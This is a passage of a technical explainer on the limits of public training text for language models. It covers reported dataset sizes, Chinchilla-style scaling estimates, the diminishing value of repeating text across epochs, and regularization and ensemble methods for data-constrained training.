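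In a few fields, new writing can't add to the stock of text. For *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), researchers assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish published before 1918 and trained models on nothing else. That collection can grow only if libraries scan more old books, so its size limited how large the models could sensibly be. The model with 349 million parameters had 19.2 unique tokens per parameter, almost exactly the compute-optimal ratio. That came to about 6.7 billion tokens in all, and the model was trained on them twice. Although they had reached the limit for their field, the researchers also trained larger models on the same collection. Those models had less unique text per parameter and depended more on repetition.

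Money, rather than scarce text, can be what limits a small-language project. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) documents a model trained mainly for Tamil on a total budget of $5,000. The developers set aside about $4,000 for pre-training. At the speed they expected from eight rented chips, this would pay for training a 2.5-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, or about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They based the length of the run on their budget, so more Tamil text alone would not have made it longer.

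### How large are the published runs?

The largest single dataset is the figure to compare with the stock of public text, but public information about the datasets for recent models is incomplete. Several developers publish token counts. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had pre-trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, among the highest figures any developer has given. Some of that text came from earlier Qwen models rather than people.

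The Korean developer Motif trained a model on 12.5 trillion tokens in 2026, including text collected as late as March of that year, according to *Motif 3* (2026). Its tokenizer can merge several words into one token, so it needs fewer tokens for the same text. Any of the other tokenizers Motif compared would have produced more than 15 trillion tokens. The choice of tokenizer therefore matters when comparing datasets of similar size, but it makes little difference when comparing a dataset with a stock of text whose size is uncertain by a factor of ten.

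*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a model from SK Telecom, another Korean company. The company planned a first stage of about 8 trillion tokens but stopped after 6.4 trillion, then added 1.4, 0.22 and 0.14 trillion in later stages. A shortage of text can't have ended the first stage, since part of the planned amount was left unused. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives counts for two open models from 2025, taken from the developers' own reports. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 8 trillion tokens and then on another 3.2 trillion. The Allen Institute for AI trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5.93 trillion and then on another 0.15 trillion.

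| Model | Year | Tokens (trillions) | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 | Pre-training, with some machine-written text |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 | Pre-training; over 15 with other tokenizers |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 11.2 | Pre-training and later stages before fine-tuning |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 | Four stages of pre-training |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 6.1 | Pre-training and later stages before fine-tuning |
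| Qwen3.5-Omni | 2026 | about 4 | One later stage; 0.92 is text, the rest sound, images and video |

The table lists training tokens, including any repeats, so the number of unique tokens may be smaller. If some of the text is machine-written, the amount of human writing is smaller still. Each count is therefore an upper limit on the public human writing in that run.

A much larger survey supports the general picture. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected 257 base models (models that have finished pre-training but not the later training that turns them into assistants) whose developers had stated both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. They give the ratio of tokens to parameters and not the size of each dataset:

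| Type of model | Median training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | about 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts models | 1,640 per active parameter |

The first three rows are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. GLM-5, for example, activates 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5* (2026).

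The ratios differ by a factor of more than thirty, but the datasets behind them are much closer in size. A model with half a billion parameters would need 3.4 trillion tokens to match the median for its group. One with 8 billion parameters would need 8.3 trillion, and one with 70 billion would need 14.7 trillion. The largest model has 140 times as many parameters as the smallest but would need only about four times as much text. A high ratio in a small model therefore doesn't mean that its developer has nearly run out of web text.

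The survey doesn't establish how large the largest runs are. Its sources include reports from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Google's open Gemma family. It has none from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, and none for Google's Gemini, which fits Stanford HAI's finding about undisclosed dataset sizes. These companies train some of the most capable models, so the runs most likely to be near the limit have no published figures.

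Outsiders can only estimate the dataset sizes of leading runs from their compute. Assuming 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, Villalobos and colleagues estimated about 13 trillion tokens each for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. If compute has kept growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and data has grown with its square root, datasets have grown about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a leading run two and a half years after the end of 2023 would use nearly 100 trillion tokens, about a third of the effective stock.

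That calculation is weak evidence about any real model, because the 20-to-1 ratio is an assumption and companies may have put the additional compute into larger models or into the training that follows pre-training. But the published counts don't rule out its result, so Motif 3 and Qwen3 don't show that every developer is still far from the limit.

### Have the best corpora already run out?

Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens equal 12% of the 300 trillion in the effective stock, but some researchers write as though the limit had already arrived. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) states that the "high-quality public text corpora used for frontier training have been exhausted", which forces developers to repeat text. Huang and colleagues also claim that high-quality text now limits pre-training more than compute does.

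Chudnovsky and colleagues cite two works for their statement. One is the 2024 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, which has a median date of 2028. The other is a guide by Shayne Longpre and colleagues to how the age, quality and toxicity of training data affect a model, which is separate from Longpre's audit of blocked websites. Neither work measured how much of the stock a run in 2026 had used. The statement is background to an experiment on repeated documents, whose results don't depend on it.

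But whether the statement is true depends on what counts as the stock. Chudnovsky and colleagues name several well-known filtered datasets, including Dolma, which has 3 trillion tokens. Any of the larger runs would have to go through Dolma several times if it used no other data. The next table compares runs of 15 trillion and 36 trillion tokens with larger stocks.

| Stock | Size (trillions) | Share used by 15 trillion | Share used by 36 trillion |
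|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 3 | 500% | 1,200% |
| Usable Common Crawl text, unique | 13–52 | 29–115% | 69–277% |
| Usable text on the indexed web, unique | 51–204 | 7–29% | 18–71% |
| Effective stock, with repetition | 300 | 5% | 12% |

A developer who can use only Common Crawl and filters it strictly has run out of the best text. A run of 36 trillion tokens needs almost three times as much as that developer has. A company with its own crawler or looser filters still has a good deal of unused text. Comparing a published run with the effective stock does not show that public text is exhausted.

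The last row allows for training on the same text more than once, so the rows with unique tokens better show how much text remains unused. In those rows, the limit is much closer. Every percentage is an upper bound, because the two runs may have included repeats, code or machine-written text.

The remaining disagreement is about how much of the text is good enough to use. Villalobos and colleagues note that in Max Marion's filtering experiment, using the discarded text seemed to bring no benefit over repeating the best tenth, which favours a strict cutoff. If this also holds for the largest models, the usable part of Common Crawl is about 13 trillion tokens, and several developers have already used more than that. If well-filtered text from further down the ranking still helps, which is the assumption behind the upper end of the 10% to 40% range, the usable part is up to four times as large.

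Developers now repeat text, but that doesn't show which of these two views is correct. Huang and colleagues describe training on the best sources for several epochs as common practice. A developer may do that because no new text is left, or because a second pass through a good textbook teaches the model more than a first pass through a page of advertising.

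## How much can a larger model still gain when the text stays fixed?

Wherever the line for usable text falls, a developer who has put all of it into one run can still spend more on computation. The simplest way is to train a larger model on the same text. The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much that would help:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted the three-term loss formula to the final losses of more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Each term represents a different source of error.

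E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because many different words could follow a phrase like "She ordered a". A / N^α is the error from having a limited number of parameters. Even a perfectly trained model of size N would fall short of the ideal predictor by this amount. B / D^β is the error from training on only a sample of text, with a limited number of updates. The exponents α and β set how quickly the two errors shrink as N and D grow.

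Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so these constants give it a loss of

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

A loss of 1.97 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 14% (e^−1.97). The ideal predictor would give it about 16%. Doubling the parameters would remove 21% of the size term and leave the data term unchanged. Doubling the tokens would remove 22% of the data term.

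### The compute that takes a run to the limit

Solving the earlier formula for a compute-optimal run, D = √(20C / 6), for compute gives

C = 6D² / 20 = 0.3 D².

Villalobos and colleagues estimate an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens at the projected date of full use. With that stock, the formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to their figure of about 5 × 10²⁸. With the 300 trillion tokens in their summary, it gives 2.7 × 10²⁸. Because the formula squares D, their 90% interval for the stock gives a wide range of compute, from 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

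A run that overtrains reaches the limit with less compute. If the developer uses k times as many tokens per parameter, N falls to D/(20k) and

C = 0.3 D² / k.

The next table applies both formulas to four amounts of text.

| Text in the run | Compute-optimal | Overtrained fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 13 trillion tokens (strictly filtered Common Crawl) | 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 60 trillion (a low estimate of unique usable text) | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
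| 300 trillion (effective stock) | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 400 trillion (effective stock at the projected date) | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | 9.6 × 10²⁷ |

Villalobos and colleagues give about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for fivefold overtraining, which corresponds to a stock of roughly 320 trillion tokens. The figures in the last two rows are low because the effective stock counts useful repeats, and a real run would process more tokens than the table shows.

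To decide how much overtraining to expect, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer who maximises profit:

profit = I × (P − 2N) − 6ND.

The developer sells I tokens at a price of P each, with P measured in the same units as compute. A finished model needs about 2N operations per token. Demand rises as the model improves and falls as the price goes up, and r and h set how strongly it responds to each. With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable ratio is close to 20 tokens per parameter. Raising h to 2 leads to about fivefold overtraining, and r = 10 with h = 2.4 leads to about a hundredfold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These are trial values rather than estimates from sales, so the results show only that heavy overtraining could make commercial sense.

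Overtraining raises the loss only slightly. With 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a fivefold overtrained run on 300 trillion tokens ends with a loss about 0.002 higher than that of a compute-optimal run, which would need only 134 trillion tokens. Training a model five times larger on the same 300 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.009 and brings the run to the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

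### When only the model grows

Suppose a compute-optimal run trains a model with 15 trillion parameters on 300 trillion tokens, using 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the size term is 0.0126 and the data term is 0.0106. Adding the constant term of 1.8172 gives a predicted loss of 1.8404.

If the developer now adds parameters but no text, the size term shrinks towards zero and the data term stays at 0.0106. The loss approaches

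E + B / D^β = 1.8172 + 0.0106 = 1.8278.

In the formula, more compute cannot get below this floor without more text. The next table compares this case with one where text is unlimited and the developer keeps to 20 tokens per parameter. Compute increases tenfold with each row.

| Total compute, relative to the start | Loss reduction, text fixed | Loss reduction, text growing | FLOP per 0.001 of loss, text fixed | FLOP per 0.001 of loss, text growing |
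|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 10 times | 0.0069 | 0.0078 | 3.5 × 10²⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁸ |
| from 10 to 100 | 0.0031 | 0.0052 | 7.8 × 10²⁹ | 4.7 × 10²⁹ |
| from 100 to 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0034 | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 7.1 × 10³⁰ |
| from 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0023 | 3.9 × 10³² | 1.1 × 10³² |

The last two columns show marginal cost, the cost of the next unit of improvement, averaged over each step. It already rises steeply with unlimited text, by a factor of about 15 with every row, and fixing the amount of text raises that factor to about 22.

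The first tenfold increase in compute brings 89% of the improvement that it would have brought with more text. The share then falls to 60%, 41% and 28%. A larger model can gain only 0.0126 in total before it reaches the floor, and the first step takes up more than half of that. Close to the floor, the compute needed for a further improvement rises without bound.

Achieving the results in the "text growing" columns would take about 950 trillion tokens for a tenfold increase in compute and 3,000 trillion for a hundredfold increase. The larger figure is about what Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the whole web before any filtering.

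### Two more orders of magnitude, or one?

Villalobos and colleagues made a similar calculation, which they call a toy model. They fixed the text at 300 trillion tokens, increased the number of parameters and calculated how much compute would reach the same loss under compute-optimal scaling with unlimited text. They call this strategy undertraining, since the model gets fewer tokens per parameter than is optimal. They found that it could deliver the equivalent of up to two further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling, but would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute to do so. They thought this could keep progress going for another three to six years, at a falling rate, before it levelled off.

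With the text fixed and the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, which the toy model also uses, ten times the compute gives the same gain as a 7.4-fold increase under compute-optimal scaling. A hundred times the compute is equivalent to a 25-fold increase, and a thousand times to a 46-fold increase. The floor corresponds to an 83-fold increase, or 1.9 orders of magnitude, and no finite model reaches it. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a thousandfold increase would take a little over four years, but Villalobos and colleagues expect that growth to slow.

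With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28), the data term at 300 trillion tokens is 0.036, more than three times as large. The floor then corresponds to only about 8 times the starting compute, or 0.9 orders of magnitude.

Besiroglu and colleagues explain why the printed constants are unreliable. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the 2022 paper's graphs. They left five outliers out of their main fit, all from models with very little text for their size. The printed constants fitted the remaining 240 points badly, partly because they had been rounded. The 2022 paper's source file has β as 0.2849, and cutting it to 0.28 makes the data term about 18% too large at 300 trillion tokens. The program searching for the best constants had also stopped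 too early, which the original researchers confirmed. This early stop produced error bars so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Muennighoff and colleagues made another fit using data from the web dataset C4, assuming α and β are equal, at about 0.353. The next table applies all these fits to a run on 300 trillion tokens.

| Constants | Data term | Gain from a larger model, starting at 20 tokens per parameter | Gain, starting at the fit's own best ratio |
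|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 0.036 | 0.9 orders of magnitude | 1.7 |
| 2022, before rounding | 0.031 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 2024 refit | 0.011 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2024 refit with the outliers kept | 0.004 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| C4 fit | 0.012 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The third column ranges from 0.9 to 3.7, which is a factor of about 600 in compute. Most of that spread comes from the starting point. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the 2022 constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla itself at 20. The ratio also changes with scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that

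D/N is proportional to C^((α − β)/(α + β)),

so it stays constant only if α and β are about equal. With the printed constants it keeps rising, and by 300 trillion tokens it has reached about 210. By that fit, a run at 20 tokens per parameter already has a model ten times too large, and has used up much of the available gain before the calculation starts.

The last column removes this mismatch by starting each calculation at the ratio that the fit itself recommends. The gain in orders of magnitude is then

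(1/α + 1/β) × log₁₀(1 + β/α),

which doesn't depend on A, B or the amount of text. All five fits give between 1.7 and 1.9. The 0.9 in the first row therefore isn't a good reason to think that larger models would help much less than the toy model suggests. It combines constants that call for a small model with a run designed around a large one. The 3.7 deserves little weight either, because with the outliers included the estimate of B is 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650.

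### How far the formula can stretch

All these results depend on extrapolating the formula far beyond the original experiments. A model with 15 trillion parameters is over 900 times larger than the largest one in the 2022 fit, and 300 trillion tokens is 600 times more text. Over a 600-fold increase in text, an error of 0.02 in β, its standard error in the refit, changes the data term by about 14%. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute budgets than a simple power law predicts, so they may have overestimated the best size for very large runs.

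Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested how well the formula extrapolates. It described the losses well when fitted to all the compute budgets in the 2022 data. They then fitted it only to the cheaper runs and used it to predict the expensive ones, whose highest budget was fifty times that of the cheaper group. The formula was less accurate in this test, and its accuracy fell further as the gap in compute widened. A run at the limit of the text would use about nine million times as much compute as the largest fixed budget in the 2022 experiments, which was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

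The shape of the formula may also be wrong for very large models. In the formula, loss always falls as N grows. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) adds a term for overfitting, so beyond a certain size a larger model does worse on the same text. If this is right, some of the gains in the lower rows of the marginal cost table don't exist.

Better training methods also appear to lower the floor on loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on several passes over the same 200 million tokens of web text. With carefully tuned settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43. When they instead combined the predictions of many separately trained 300-million-parameter models, the estimated floor was 3.34, and further tuning lowered it to 3.27. The dataset was tiny, though, and nobody has shown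 the same gain at hundreds of trillions of tokens.

### Is a small drop in loss worth having?

Lowering the loss from 1.8404 to the floor would raise the average probability of the correct token from 15.9% to 16.1%. Even small differences in loss can go with noticeable differences in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on much less text. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.026 lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%.

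The whole remaining gain from larger models at the limit is 0.0126, about half of that gap. It may not be worth half as many points, because the two models also differed in their training algorithm, and the same drop in loss could matter more or less for a far stronger model. Despite its lower loss, Chinchilla also did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

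A larger model also takes more compute each time someone uses it. At about 2 operations per parameter for each token, the model with 15 trillion parameters needs 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per token it generates. A model with a hundred times as many parameters needs 3 × 10¹⁵. Developers who already accept a slightly higher loss to keep their models small would have to reverse that choice, and many would probably stop adding parameters well before the loss reaches its floor.

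A developer could avoid part of this cost by training a large system and then teaching a smaller model to imitate it, a method called distillation. Kim and colleagues distilled a group of eight models into a single model one eighth the group's total size, and it kept 83% of the group's improvement. The developer would still have to pay for training the large system.

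## What is it worth to train on the same text again?

A developer who has run out of new text can also keep the model at its current size and train it on the same text again. This increases the compute needed for training, but not the compute needed to run the finished model. Before 2023, developers trained most large language models for a single pass through the text, and some researchers advised against any reuse.

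Muennighoff and colleagues tested that advice with more than 400 training runs, using models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion tokens per run. In one group of experiments, they fixed the model's size and the number of training tokens, and varied only how many of those tokens were new. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes through 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass through 178 billion.

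The average scores of 4.2-billion-parameter models on 19 language tasks also barely changed up to about four epochs, but began to drop with more epochs. With 44 epochs, the loss started to rise partway through training.

### A formula for repeated text

Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. If the fraction is 15/16, the second pass is worth 94% of the first and the third 88%. Even an endless series of passes then adds up to only 16 times the value of the first. A smooth curve gives nearly the same totals:

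D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of extra epochs after the first. D' is the equivalent number of fresh tokens, and it replaces D in the loss formula. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. R* is about 15 in the best fit to the runs, so D' has a ceiling of about U + 15U, or 16U.

The formula also gives the compute price of each further gain. A repeated token takes the same 6N FLOP to process as a new one. After R extra epochs, each further repeated token adds only e^(−R/R*) of a fresh-equivalent token, which is the slope of the curve. One more fresh-equivalent token therefore costs

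6N × e^(R/R*) FLOP.

The next table applies both formulas with R* at 15. Prices are multiples of the compute for a fresh token.

| Epochs | Fresh-equivalent tokens | Average price so far | Price of the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 U | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 U | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 6.6 U | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 U | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 14.9 U | 2.7 | 13 |

The last column shows the marginal compute, which is the compute needed to gain the equivalent of one more fresh token. It rises much faster than the average. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it goes from 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP when the text is fresh to 5.7 × 10¹² FLOP after 39 extra epochs.

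Suppose a developer has 60 trillion unique tokens, a low estimate of the usable text on the indexed web. Matching a run on 300 trillion new tokens, five times as many and the highest multiplier in the 2024 forecast, would take 5.7 passes. The developer would process 339 trillion tokens, using 13% more compute than the run on new text. Matching 600 trillion new tokens would take 14.7 passes and 47% more compute. Matching 900 trillion would take about 42 passes and 2.8 times the compute, and no number of passes would match 960 trillion.

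Doubling the number of passes doubles the compute, but the benefit gets smaller with each doubling. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, going from 4 to 8 epochs shrinks the data term of the loss by 19%, almost as much as the 22% from doubling the amount of new text. Going from 16 to 32 epochs shrinks it by 10%, and going from 40 to 80 by only about 2%.

### Why another pass can make a model worse

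In this formula, another pass always helps a little. In real runs, extra passes can make a model worse because it overfits, memorising details of its training text that don't recur elsewhere. Its predictions keep improving on that text but get worse on other text. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that their formula leaves out overfitting, and expected that suitable regularization could prevent it.

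Regularization is any change to training that discourages memorising. The usual method for language models is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. In simplified form, the update becomes

new value = old value − step size × (slope of the loss + λ × old value).

Weight decay pulls every parameter toward zero during training. A parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero, so a detail from a single document leaves a weaker trace. The constant λ (lambda) sets the strength of the pull, and developers usually choose 0.1.

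Kim and colleagues found that this value is far too low for heavily repeated text. At the usual setting, a 300-million-parameter model trained on their 200 million tokens improved for a while with more epochs and then got worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each size.

They then tuned weight decay, step size and epochs together. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss kept falling as the models grew, up to 140 times the compute-optimal size for so little text. The best number of epochs was still only 8 to 16.

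### Averaging separately trained models

Kim and colleagues lowered the floor further with ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models. The models in an ensemble differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training text. One theory is that each model learns some of the useful patterns in the text and misses others, so the group covers more of them.

They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the best ensembles would reach a loss of 3.17, compared with a lowest possible loss of 3.43 for single models with strong weight decay. Training in the usual way would need 5.17 times as much text to match the ensembles, even with unlimited compute and repetition. Nobody has trained such an ensemble. The estimate comes from extending one curve to infinitely many models and another to infinitely large ones, then using a third to convert the loss into an amount of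 text.

The savings are smaller but still large when no quantity is taken to infinity. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the usual method did with 3.75 times as much text, and a single model of that size with strong weight decay did as well as the usual method did with 2.09 times as much. The usual method also repeats its text, so these savings come on top of the ordinary gain from repetition.

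If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the paper's rule of thumb for ensembles implies, the group used about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is roughly 11,000 times the 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP needed for a single compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens. Training one model repeatedly on the same text would also require some of that extra compute.

Kim and colleagues also trained a finished 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion available tokens. This comparison probably overstates the ensemble's advantage, because the larger run kept its original settings. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and they might have helped the larger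 run too.

### A penalty for repetition

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put overfitting into the loss formula itself. The simplest version is

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U.

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term is a penalty that grows with the number of extra epochs and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases. The constant P measures how strongly a training method overfits. Each pass reduces the third term by less than the one before, while the penalty keeps growing, so the loss eventually rises. In the experiments, the penalty grew faster than in proportion to R, and a version of the formula with more constants allows for that.

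Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters on up to 6 billion unique tokens, for as many as 16 epochs. Their formula fitted these runs much better than the earlier one did, and it also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs better. They then used each formula to divide 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP between model size and epochs, given 500 million unique tokens, and trained the three resulting models.

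| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The best of the three runs used a much larger model and fewer epochs, although Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended putting more of any extra compute into epochs than into parameters.

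Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the older formula. Muennighoff and colleagues took those constants from another group's experiments, and they explained only 71% of the variation in the Muennighoff group's own single-epoch runs. Constants fitted to those runs explain 99%, and with them the two analyses agree.

### Measuring the second pass

Both formulas infer the value of a repeat from a curve fitted to many runs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured it more directly. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, with each size trained on different amounts of new text. For every run on repeated text, they could then look up how much new text would have produced the same loss in a model of the same size.

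A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Later epochs were worth less than the older formula implies. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs,

where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter. That gives 5.5 epochs at the compute-optimal ratio of 20. At the 214 tokens per parameter of the larger Llama 3, it gives about 10. With R* at 15, the older formula doesn't reach the same point until 25 epochs.

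Repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average across all the repeats, so those in the latest pass are worth less than half. Gaining the equivalent of one more fresh token by repeating text therefore takes more than twice as much compute as training on a fresh one. If this result held for very large runs, 5.5 passes through 60 trillion tokens would be worth about 195 trillion fresh tokens, compared with 293 trillion under the older formula. The multiplier would be a little over 3, within the 2024 forecast's range of 2 to 5.

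Chai and Xiong also compared repeated runs with runs on the same total number of new tokens. The extra loss from repetition was close to

0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = R × N / U.

This combines epochs, parameters and unique tokens in the same way as the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. The result is in bits per byte, which measures loss per byte of text instead of per token.

By these fits, extra compute eventually raises the loss. With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss came from training a model with 164 million parameters for 5.3 epochs. That run takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 35 times as much as a compute-optimal single pass. Within the range that Chai and Xiong tested, using more compute for either parameters or epochs raised the predicted loss. They add that still larger models with fewer than 5 training tokens per parameter might do better, so this loss isn't a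 strict lower bound even for their method.

The best number of passes depends heavily on whether the amount of text grows with the model. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same 1 billion tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed close to 4. Developers who have run out of public text also have a fixed amount to train on. If they enlarge the model, they can usefully repeat the text fewer times, so the gains from a larger model and from more passes don't simply add up.

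The order of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the dataset many times in a row instead of making full passes, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

### Repeating only part of the text

Developers often repeat only their best sources, and their filters can also miss duplicates. Chudnovsky and colleagues studied the harm from duplicates by filling 10% of each run with repeated documents and the rest with new ones. They varied only how many times each repeated document appeared.

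The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens, each repeated around 155 times. That run ended with the same loss as a run without repeats that used 67% of the compute. A model can memorise a very small pool without much harm to the rest of its training, and a large pool with few repeats is close to ordinary text. Pools in between seem to use up the most model capacity.

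The loss was only a few per cent higher in the worst cases, but that corresponds to a large waste of compute because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. The 67% figure is rough because the conversion to compute relies on a curve through just six runs.

Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the most damaging number of repeats falls almost in inverse proportion to model size. But their formula can't hold for large models, because at 70 billion parameters it gives a number below one, which is meaningless.

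When Chai and Xiong repeated part of a corpus, every combination they tried did worse than the same amount of new text. The harm was about a quarter of what their formula for whole datasets implied. For the same total number of repeats, the harm was smaller when the repeats covered more documents. A few duplicates spread across a large dataset are therefore less of a concern than a moderately sized collection that appears a hundred times.

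### Which subjects bear repetition?

Repeating a specialised source can still be worthwhile when the alternative is ordinary web text rather than new text from that source. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for mathematics, code, Wikipedia and medical text. Each run repeated a fixed set of documents from one subject up to seven times and filled the rest with web pages used only once. The total number of tokens stayed the same, so each repeat replaced web text.

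They then measured the loss on held-out text from the same subject. The loss was lowest after about five passes for mathematics and after fewer for the other three subjects. The share of unique specialised text in the run made almost no difference to the best number of passes.

Li and colleagues report that text on subjects with a lower final loss could be repeated more times without harm. That seems to conflict with the results of Chai and Xiong, who found that repetition did more harm with more predictable sources. After 16 epochs, the loss of their model for GitHub code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss of their model for books had not risen.

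Chai and Xiong measured predictability by the frequencies of single tokens and trained each model on one source alone. Li and colleagues measured it by the loss of the finished model and mixed each subject with web text, and their pattern comes from only four subjects. Both studies found that code tolerates less repetition than some other kinds of text, but neither gives a reliable rule for a new subject.

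*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) shows that repeating text too many times can make a model's loss much higher. Each run drew 80% of its tokens from a pool of 100 million specialised tokens and the rest from general text. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical and scientific writing, a 520-million-parameter model had a loss about 0.5 lower after 8 passes than after 16. The shorter run did better in all twelve paired comparisons, with half as many training tokens.

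For other sources, the best numbers tested at that size were 8 passes for biomedical papers from PubMed and 12 for court decisions. A developer who copied the best number from an 80-million-parameter model would have ended with a loss 0.85 higher on PubMed and 2.49 higher on the court decisions.

In Wang and Kanamori's experiments, larger models needed fewer passes, but Li and colleagues found that the number needed rose slightly with model size. The results differ because Wang and Kanamori used the same pool of text for every model, while Li and colleagues gave larger models more text.

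### Is rising loss a hard stop?

If another pass over the text raises the loss, a developer can discard the result and keep the best earlier model, losing only the compute used for the failed attempt. Of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended up worse. A developer who saw this in small trials would plan a shorter run. Rising loss therefore limits how much compute is worth using with a given training method.

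A better training method can make use of more repetition. Lovelace and colleagues compared the usual weight decay of 0.1 with 1.0, using the model size and number of epochs that their formula recommended for each. All the runs had 250 million unique tokens.

| Compute | Perplexity, λ = 0.1 | Perplexity, λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
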